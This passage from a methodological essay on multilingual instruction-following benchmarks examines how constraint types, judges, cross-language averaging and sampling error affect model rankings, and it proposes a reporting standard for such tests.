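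The labels don't support that conclusion, because they cover different things:

| Source | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Format | Question-and-answer layouts, headings, templates |
| Li and colleagues | Numerical | Limits on sentences or paragraphs, numbers of items, ranges |
| Jayakumar and colleagues | Format | JSON, bullet points, highlighted sections, placeholders, two answers |
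| Jayakumar and colleagues | Length | Numbers of words, sentences and paragraphs |
| Vasileva | Structural | Mainly numbers of words, sentences and paragraphs |
| Vasileva | Format | Tables, bullet lists, code blocks |
| *IFMTBench* | Structure | Keeping an existing JSON, HTML, CSV or Markdown file intact |

Vasileva's structural group corresponds to counting and length in the other tests. Tables and bullet lists form a separate format group that declines more slowly, as these individual constraints show:

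| Constraint | Vasileva's group | Met when alone | Starting accuracy lost per added constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set number of paragraphs | Structural | 100% | 6.5% |
| Set number of sentences | Structural | 100% | 6.0% |
| Sentence initials that spell a word | Lexical | 99% | 5.8% |
| Table | Format | 94% | 4.5% |
| Bullet list | Format | 99% | 4.5% |
| Include given words | Lexical | 98% | 3.2% |
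| Describe a scene in JSON | Relational | 93% | 3.1% |
| Avoid a given word | Lexical | 98% | 1.1% |

The decline in accuracy also varies within the lexical group. Accuracy falls almost as fast when sentence initials must spell a word as when the response must have a set number of sentences, probably because spelling the word also requires the right number of sentences.

Both studies use the word "structure", but their results differ most clearly for JSON. In Vasileva's test, producing JSON is among the constraints least affected when others are added. In *IFMTBench*, scores for keeping data files intact fall from above 0.94 when that is the only constraint to between 0.55 and 0.72 when it is combined with others, while scores for glossary, style and context fall less. The *IFMTBench* task is stricter because the model has to translate the text inside a file without changing the keys or tags.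 Every combined item of this kind also includes a glossary, so the model has to fit prescribed terms into the file.

With the constraints sorted by what a model has to do, the evidence looks like this:

| Type | When the language changes | When constraints accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and length | Holds up fairly well | Falls fastest in English |
| Format | Holds up fairly well | Falls moderately in English, sharply for translated data files |
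| Including a keyword | Weak in Indic languages | Falls slowly in English |
| Avoiding a keyword | Holds up well | Hardly falls in English |
| Style and role | Falls most | Falls less than file structure in translation |
| Language of the answer | Depends heavily on the model | No comparable results |

Counting constraints fit the idea of a reversal best, and keyword inclusion fits it in the opposite direction. Keyword avoidance doesn't fit, since it holds up both when the language changes and when requirements are added. A plausible reason is that translating a notice needn't change its number of sentences, but adding a requirement often does. If the user of a five-sentence notice also wants the bus routes and a rain date, the model has to fit both into the same five sentences. These additions don't make a ban on the word "beer" any harder to obey.

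Vasileva offers a related explanation, that accuracy declines fastest on constraints the model has to track throughout the answer. The evidence is the difference between a partial-credit score and the pass rate. A model that often writes 48 words instead of 50 evidently interprets the rule correctly but can't follow it exactly. Accuracy tended to decline faster on constraints with a larger difference, with a correlation of −0.58. An important exception is a ban on one letter, which has one of the largest differences but keeps about 95% of its starting accuracy at eight or more constraints. Most violations occur in the first fifth of the answer, so models seem to use the banned letter early or not at all.

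The reversal remains a hypothesis, even for counting. Li and colleagues' numerical constraints include small, loose limits, such as two sentences per section, and exclude word counts, while Vasileva's include exact totals for a whole text. A model might keep count of two sentences in Swahili but lose count of twelve. The two studies also used different models, and the results for added constraints come from English.

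### How the mix of constraints changes the language gap

If the types have different gaps, a test's overall gap depends on how many constraints of each type it contains. With the same mix in both languages, the overall gap in constraint-level accuracy is

G = Σₜ wₜ gₜ

where wₜ is the share of constraints that belong to type t and gₜ is the gap for that type. Suppose a model's gap between English and Swahili is 5 points on format and 25 on style. A test with 80% format and 20% style would report a gap of 9 points. With the shares reversed, it would report 21 points for the same model.

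Real tests differ this much in their mix of constraints. About two-fifths of the constraints that Li and colleagues added in XIFBench concern style or situation, while IFEval has none of either. A translated IFEval would therefore tend to show a smaller gap in Swahili than XIFBench, even if both tests were free of errors.

Constraints that exist only in one language can have an even larger effect. In M-IFEval, they make up 88 of the 226 Japanese constraints. Dussolle and colleagues give the Japanese scores of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without them, and the other models' scores follow from the published totals:

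| Model | English | Japanese, all constraints | Gap | Japanese, shared constraints only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.7% | 75.7% | 11.0 | 84.8% | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1% | 77.0% | 11.1 | 81.2% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 70.4% | 18.2 | 79.7% | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.0% | 65.9% | 20.1 | 73.2% | 12.8 |
| Average of eight models | 85.5% | 70.3% | 15.2 | 78.6% | 6.9 |

More than half of the average gap disappears when the Japanese-only constraints are left out. The remaining 7 points still can't be attributed to language alone, because the Japanese prompts are new and the English score includes constraints on word count and capital letters. Of the two best models, Claude leads on the full Japanese test and o1 leads on the shared constraints.

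The Spanish scores are just as sensitive to a few items. Models averaged 62% on the Spanish-only constraints, but would have averaged 89% without the two that count ñ and ü, which account for 8 of the 24 items.

The right mix of constraint types depends on the purpose. A software company that needs valid JSON in Hindi should weight the types differently from a publisher that needs a consistent tone. Benchmark authors can let readers apply their own weights by publishing the number of constraints and the accuracy for each type in each language. They also need to state which constraints each label covers, because current papers use "format", "keyword" and "structure" differently.

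Most current tests are too small to score each constraint type separately. With four prompts per type, a single answer changes a model's score by 25 points. Around 100 prompts per type and language would reduce the margin of error to about 10 points for a score near 50%. Rules such as avoiding katakana belong in a test for Japanese users, but the score comparison with English should exclude them.

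## What the scores can say when models are compared across languages

A housing association in Mombasa wants a model to write notices in Swahili, each with about five constraints. Its staff find a multilingual test on which model A has a higher average than model B, and they choose A. Their choice rests on four premises:

- The prompts and checks are equivalent across languages.
- The models keep their order as prompts gain constraints.
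- The average over all languages represents Swahili.
- The difference between the two scores is larger than sampling error.

### Faulty prompts and the order of the models

Measurement equivalence often fails, but the staff in Mombasa can reasonably answer that they are comparing two models on the same Swahili prompts, so a prompt that no model can pass lowers the scores of A and B equally.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of reasoning errors, describes a multilingual test in which all twelve models scored zero in both Chinese and Bengali in one round. A Chinese reviewer found that one model had correctly solved the translated problem, but the reference answer was for a different problem. In the other rounds, accuracy in Chinese was 30.6%. The zeros make it unsafe to rank the languages on this test, but they can't change the order of the models, because every model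 received the same zero.

Other faults favour one model over another. A program that accepts "müzik" but not "müziği" penalises whichever model more often uses the word as an object, however good its Turkish is. The source of the prompts can affect the comparison even more. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were within 2 points of each other on IndicIFEval's translated Hindi prompts, but 19 points apart on its prompts based on native Hindi texts.

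Model rankings on translated and native tests often agree. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared rankings on native knowledge tests with rankings on translations of MMLU, a widely used English exam. Agreement was strongest where the two covered similar school subjects. It was weakest for SwedishFacts, with a Kendall correlation of 0.51, meaning that about three in four pairs of models were ranked in the same order. SwedishFacts has only 224 questions, so chance probably explains some of the disagreement. But even close agreement is weak evidence that a translation is a valid substitute, because strong models do well on almost any test. A translated Swahili test is therefore safer for telling a strong model from a weak one than for choosing between two strong ones.

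### Whether longer prompts change the order

In English, models ranked by pass rate mostly keep their order as constraints are added. *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* found similar stability in other kinds of test. Rankings hardly changed across 264,761 paraphrased questions. They also held on a harder version of SWE-bench, a software repair test, even though scores fell from 93.9% to 77.8%.

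Arithmetic also supports the premise. If each model misses constraints independently and at a fixed rate, the one that is better at single constraints will pass more prompts, however many constraints each prompt contains.

Missed constraints aren't independent of one another, and in XIFBench this is enough to change how models rank. Llama 3.1 70B met more individual constraints than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Hindi, but Claude passed more whole prompts in each. In Hindi, Llama met 80.9% of constraints to Claude's 76.1%, but passed 42.7% of prompts to Claude's 43.5%. Claude's misses must have been concentrated in fewer answers. Its two Hindi scores would be close to those reported if, for example, one answer in nine missed every constraint and the others met 86% of theirs.

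Claude leads on whole prompts by only 1 to 6 points, and some of these leads may be due to chance. The pattern still matters to a buyer because staff who can spot a completely failed notice and ask for another would prefer Claude's kind of error, while someone who repairs each notice by hand might prefer Llama's.

Nobody has published a full ranking of models at each number of constraints in a low-resource language. Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against added constraints for only three of their nine models, so how the other six rank on the longest Swahili prompts is unknown.

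### How one language can decide an average

Average scores across languages are a fair guide to how models compare in Swahili if models rank in much the same order in every language. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exam questions from 91 languages. In most languages the ranking was close to the overall ranking, but first place varied more. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average, 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5, and came first in 55 languages. Another model beat it in each of the other 36, and in eight of those the margin was statistically significant.

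The researchers also translated the questions into English. GPT-5.5 then had the best average by only 0.1 points, and it did not come first on the questions from 63 of the 91 languages. A lead that small gives almost no information about any particular language.

INCLUDE-2.0 tests factual knowledge, including local laws and customs. A model's ability to write three bullet points may vary less from place to place, so the leader could change less often in instruction following. XIFBench shows that it can change, however. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's lead over Qwen2.5 72B in percentage points, with a minus sign where Qwen is ahead:

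| Language | Individual constraints | Whole prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | +1.2 | +3.2 |
| Chinese | −5.7 | −14.4 |
| Russian | −1.9 | −6.7 |
| Arabic | −9.0 | −17.0 |
| Hindi | −1.4 | −8.6 |
| Swahili | +32.5 | +24.4 |
| Average | +2.6 | −3.2 |

Llama has the higher average on individual constraints (82.2% to 79.6%) but the lower average on whole prompts (49.3% to 52.5%). In each language, the same model leads on both measures, so the reversal comes entirely from averaging across languages.

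Qwen has small leads over Llama in four languages, while Llama has a large lead in Swahili. Scoring whole prompts instead of individual constraints widens Qwen's leads and narrows Llama's, because a prompt passes only if every constraint is met. In Swahili, Qwen passes 10.4% of prompts and Llama passes 34.8%. Llama's lead in Swahili is therefore larger than Qwen's four leads combined on individual constraints, but not on whole prompts.

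The result also depends on how much weight Swahili gets. XIFBench weights its six languages equally, at 16.7% each. If the other five languages share the rest equally, Llama leads on individual constraints whenever Swahili's weight is above about 9%, but on whole prompts only when it is above about 26%. Under equal weighting, Llama therefore leads on individual constraints but not on whole prompts. A company whose customers mostly write in Arabic has no statistical reason to weight the languages equally.

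The association in Mombasa needs a model that works well in Swahili, where Llama is far ahead of Qwen on both measures. If it chose by average whole-prompt accuracy, it would pick the wrong model. It would make the same mistake using the average on Marco-Bench-MIF, where Qwen leads by 74.0% to 53.6% over 30 languages.

*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes a measure called harmony, which is high when accuracy is similar across the parts of a test. The paper divides tests by topic or skill, but the idea also applies to languages. An average across languages would not show unevenness such as Qwen's sharp drop from Hindi to Swahili.

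### Claude and GPT-4o on two tests

A model's rank can also depend on the test when the language stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is first on Marco-Bench-MIF and well behind GPT-4o on XIFBench. The Marco-Bench-MIF scores below average several measures, while the XIFBench scores are for individual constraints, so only the order within each test is comparable:

| Language | Marco-Bench-MIF, Claude | Marco-Bench-MIF, GPT-4o | XIFBench, Claude | XIFBench, GPT-4o |
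|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Russian | 80.9% | 78.6% | 84.6% | 92.7% |
| Swahili | 81.3% | 79.3% | 74.5% | 90.8% |
| All languages in the test | 80.9% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 92.2% |

Claude scores 51.8% on whole prompts in XIFBench, about 20 points below the other model's 72.2%. The difference in languages between the two tests can't fully explain why the models' order reverses, because it reverses in English too.

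The mix of constraints is one possible cause. XIFBench includes constraints on tone and role, which Marco-Bench-MIF omits, and Claude may be worse at following them than GPT-4o. Li and colleagues' breakdown by constraint type includes neither model, so nobody can check this from the published figures.

The judge, a version of GPT-4o, could also be affecting the scores. Human annotators checked its verdicts on 360 answers, all from Gemini, Qwen and GLM, so the high agreement rate isn't evidence that GPT-4o judges Claude's answers as accurately as its own.

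Two results make it less likely that the judge is the main cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash met 92.1% of constraints, almost exactly as many as GPT-4o, so the judge didn't mark down every competitor. When Xu and colleagues replaced one judge with another on ComplexIF, scores moved by 5 to 9 points, less than the 12-point gap between Claude and GPT-4o here. Neither result rules out a bias against Claude in particular.

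Claude may also have answered some non-English prompts in the wrong language. That would fit the way its misses cluster and could help explain why the gap grows from 4.5 points in English to 16.3 in Swahili. However, Zeng and colleagues found that on Marco-Bench-MIF, Claude followed explicit requests for a particular language 94.0% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 95.4%. XIFBench's prompts usually only imply the language of the answer, and a model may handle implied requests differently.

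The other test may also contribute. Claude's lead on whole prompts in Marco-Bench-MIF is 2.2 points under strict scoring but 0.9 under loose scoring, so more than half of the lead depends on details such as asterisks and opening lines. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) suggests how much answer format can change model rankings. It compared its own rankings with those from HELM, a public collection of test results. The rank correlation was 0.74 on ten tests but only 0.25 on four others that required an exact match, probably because the two teams had prompted the models differently. Both correlations are rough because the comparison covers just three models.

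All of these causes remain unproven. To separate them, researchers could have a second judge score the same XIFBench answers, report scores for each constraint type separately, and count the answers written in the wrong language.

### Sampling error and paired tests

Even a flawless test has a limited number of prompts, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. For a score p on n independent prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

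1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that passes 90% of IndicIFEval's 321 shared prompts has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/321), or about 3.3 percentage points, so its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 93%.

| Prompts | Margin at 90% | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 93 (one point on an XIFBench curve) | 6.1 points | 10.2 points |
| 321 (IndicIFEval's shared prompts) | 3.3 points | 5.5 points |
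| 541 (IFEval) | 2.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 3,457 | 1.0 point | 1.7 points |

These margins apply to one model's score. Comparing two models' intervals is the wrong test when both models answered the same prompts, because it treats their scores as independent. Some prompts are hard for every model, so a new selection with more of them would lower both scores and might hardly change the difference between them.

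A paired test uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. In Hindi, GPT-5 passed 92.8% of the 321 prompts and Gemini 3 Pro 91.0%, which is 23 failures against 29. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, ignores prompts that both models passed or both failed. It then asks how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if each disagreement were a coin toss. The answer depends on how many failures the models shared, which the scores don't show:

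| Prompts both failed | Only GPT-5 failed | Only Gemini failed | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0 | 6 | 3% |
| 12 | 11 | 17 | about 35% |
| 0 | 23 | 29 | about 49% |

Whether GPT-5's 1.9-point lead over Gemini is statistically significant depends on how much their failures overlap. If Gemini failed every prompt that GPT-5 failed and six more, the lead is significant at the 5% level. If their failures overlapped by half or less, it could easily be due to chance. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of about 4.2 points for the difference, so the lead would look like a tie however much the failures overlapped.

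Pairing also reduces the number of prompts a test needs. Suppose two models that score around 90% differ by 2 points and disagree on 8% of prompts. A paired test on about 1,570 prompts would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each model answered a different set of prompts, the same chance would require about 3,500 prompts per model. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, describes a procedure that does this calculation from the models' scores and the correlation between them. If the sample is too small, the procedure leaves the comparison unresolved.

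For constraint-level scores, the formula gives a margin of error that is too small, because missed constraints within one answer aren't independent. Researchers can avoid this by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, with all their constraints, and measuring how much the score varies. In XIFBench, they should keep all six language versions of a request together when resampling.

Small tests can still rank models well when the models differ widely in ability. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) repeatedly drew a random half of its 899 questions, and the leading model stayed first in 94% of the draws. But the paper warns that its test can't distinguish models whose scores are less than about 2 points apart. Most multilingual instruction-following tests have fewer than 899 prompts in each language.

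Picking the top model from a long list adds another error. Among many models of similar ability, the highest scorer has usually benefited from luck, so its score will tend to fall on new prompts. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined this effect on public leaderboards, including one for SWE-bench. When the SWE-bench tasks were resampled, either of the two leading models could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and 13 models shared the top tier. In a table of 20 models and 30 languages, the same error can arise 30 times, once for each language's top model.

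### Four comparisons and what each requires

People use the same table of scores to answer different questions, and some of the answers need much stronger evidence than others:

| Comparison | Example | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Two models in one language | Does GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro pass more Hindi prompts? | Same prompts, settings and checks, with faults that don't favour either model |
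| One model in two languages | How far is Gemini's Hindi behind its English? | Equivalent prompts, equally accurate checks and the same constraint mix |
| Two models' language gaps | Does Gemini lose more than GPT-5 between English and Hindi? | Faults that affect both gaps equally, a stated scale and enough prompts for four scores |
| One average over many languages | Which model is best overall? | Languages and weights that match the intended use |

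The easiest comparison is between two models in Hindi, because most faults in the Hindi test affect both. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, which is that the software around a model can raise or lower every reported score, but this effect can cancel out when two models use the same software. A ranking can therefore be reliable even where the scores are misleading, but the association can't use it to estimate how many of its notices will fail.

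When one model's Hindi score is compared with its English score, a fault in the Hindi prompts counts as a weakness of the model. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this error. Researchers can still pair the results by prompt if the Hindi and English versions correspond.

The faults in the Hindi test usually don't cancel when researchers compare two models' gaps, even though both models took the same test, because impossible prompts lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. The stronger model can therefore show the larger gap even if neither is worse in Hindi. The result can also depend on whether researchers compare percentage points or failure ratios.

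Sampling error is also largest in this comparison. On IndicIFEval, GPT-5 scores 2.2 points lower in Hindi than in English, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 4.3 points lower. These gaps differ by 2.1 points, but the margin of error on that difference would be about 5.4 points if the four scores were independent. The shared prompts probably reduce the margin, but the published averages don't support the claim that GPT-5 handles the change of language better.

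An average gap can also hide a failure in one language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested decision models on matching items in English and 13 other languages. Two of the models, Jeffan-27B-1211 and liquamen, scored an average of 3.5 and 3.7 points lower than in English. In Tamil, Jeffan-27B-1211 lost 15.0 points and liquamen lost 4.8. Without Tamil, Jeffan-27B-1211's average loss would be 2.6 points, clearly smaller than liquamen's.

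### Keeping the ranking and losing the weak points

Testing every model on every prompt in 30 languages is expensive, so researchers look for small subsets of prompts that give nearly the same results. They usually check that a subset preserves the models' overall scores and ranking. In *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, Wei (2026) proposes also checking whether the subset shows what each model is bad at, and calls this diagnostic fidelity.

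A subset of prompts can rank models correctly without showing where they are weak. For example, if model A meets 95% of format constraints and 60% of style constraints in Swahili, and model B meets 85% and 50%, a subset made up only of format prompts would correctly put A ahead but would not show that both models have trouble with style. A developer who relied on that subset could choose the better model to release but would not know that its handling of style constraints needed work.

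Wei measures diagnostic fidelity in two ways. Profile alignment is how closely a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses on the subset matches its pattern on the full test. Weakness recovery is how many of the model's weakest capabilities, usually the bottom three, can be identified from the subset. In results published on 30 November 2026, the methods that best preserved rankings did not always best preserve these diagnoses.

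Wei's method, DiagAnchor, spreads the prompts over groups of capabilities and picks representative ones based on how earlier models answered. It then uses a new model's answers to those prompts to predict the model's results on the rest. Averaged over eight multilingual benchmarks, DiagAnchor correctly identified a larger share of the three weakest capabilities than the best competing method did. The difference was 3.9 percentage points with 5% of the prompts and 9.0 points with 10%.

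For instruction following, the natural groups would be combinations of language, constraint type and number of constraints. Six languages, five constraint types and five constraint counts already make 150 groups, so a 5% sample of a 3,000-prompt test would put just one prompt in each. Prediction can fill some of the gaps, but it relies on new models failing much as earlier ones did. It is most likely to go wrong for a model like Jeffan-27B-1211, which has a single unusual weakness in Tamil.

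### A short reporting standard

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends that researchers compare models with statistical methods, analyse errors and justify the claim that a test measures what they say it does. Multilingual instruction-following tests could meet most of this by publishing five things:

- Constraint-level and prompt-level accuracy, each with its definition and with strict and loose scores kept apart.
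- Both measures for every language at every number of constraints, with the number of prompts behind each score.
- The constraint mix, meaning how many constraints of each type there are in each language, and the accuracy on each type.
- Checker errors, meaning how often the program or judge rejects good answers by native speakers and accepts bad ones, in each language.
- A 95% interval for every score and, when two models answer the same prompts, for the paired difference between them.

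A report of scores should list answers in the wrong language in a separate column, because some evaluations, such as the one for Jais 2, score them zero and others don't. It should also state the exact model version, the output limit and the amount of reasoning allowed, since any of these can change how the models rank.

For one model, the main results could look like this, with invented figures:

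| Language | Constraints per prompt | Prompts | Individual constraints met | Whole prompts passed (95% interval) | Wrong-language answers | Good answers rejected by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 400 | 95% | 95% (93–97%) | 0% | 1% |
| English | 5 | 400 | 93% | 72% (68–76%) | 0% | 2% |
| Swahili | 1 | 400 | 86% | 86% (83–89%) | 3% | 4% |
| Swahili | 5 | 400 | 82% | 46% (41–51%) | 5% | 9% |

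The last column would show that part of the Swahili gap comes from the checker. If the researchers also released the pass or fail result for each prompt, the association in Mombasa could run a paired test on just the five-constraint Swahili prompts.
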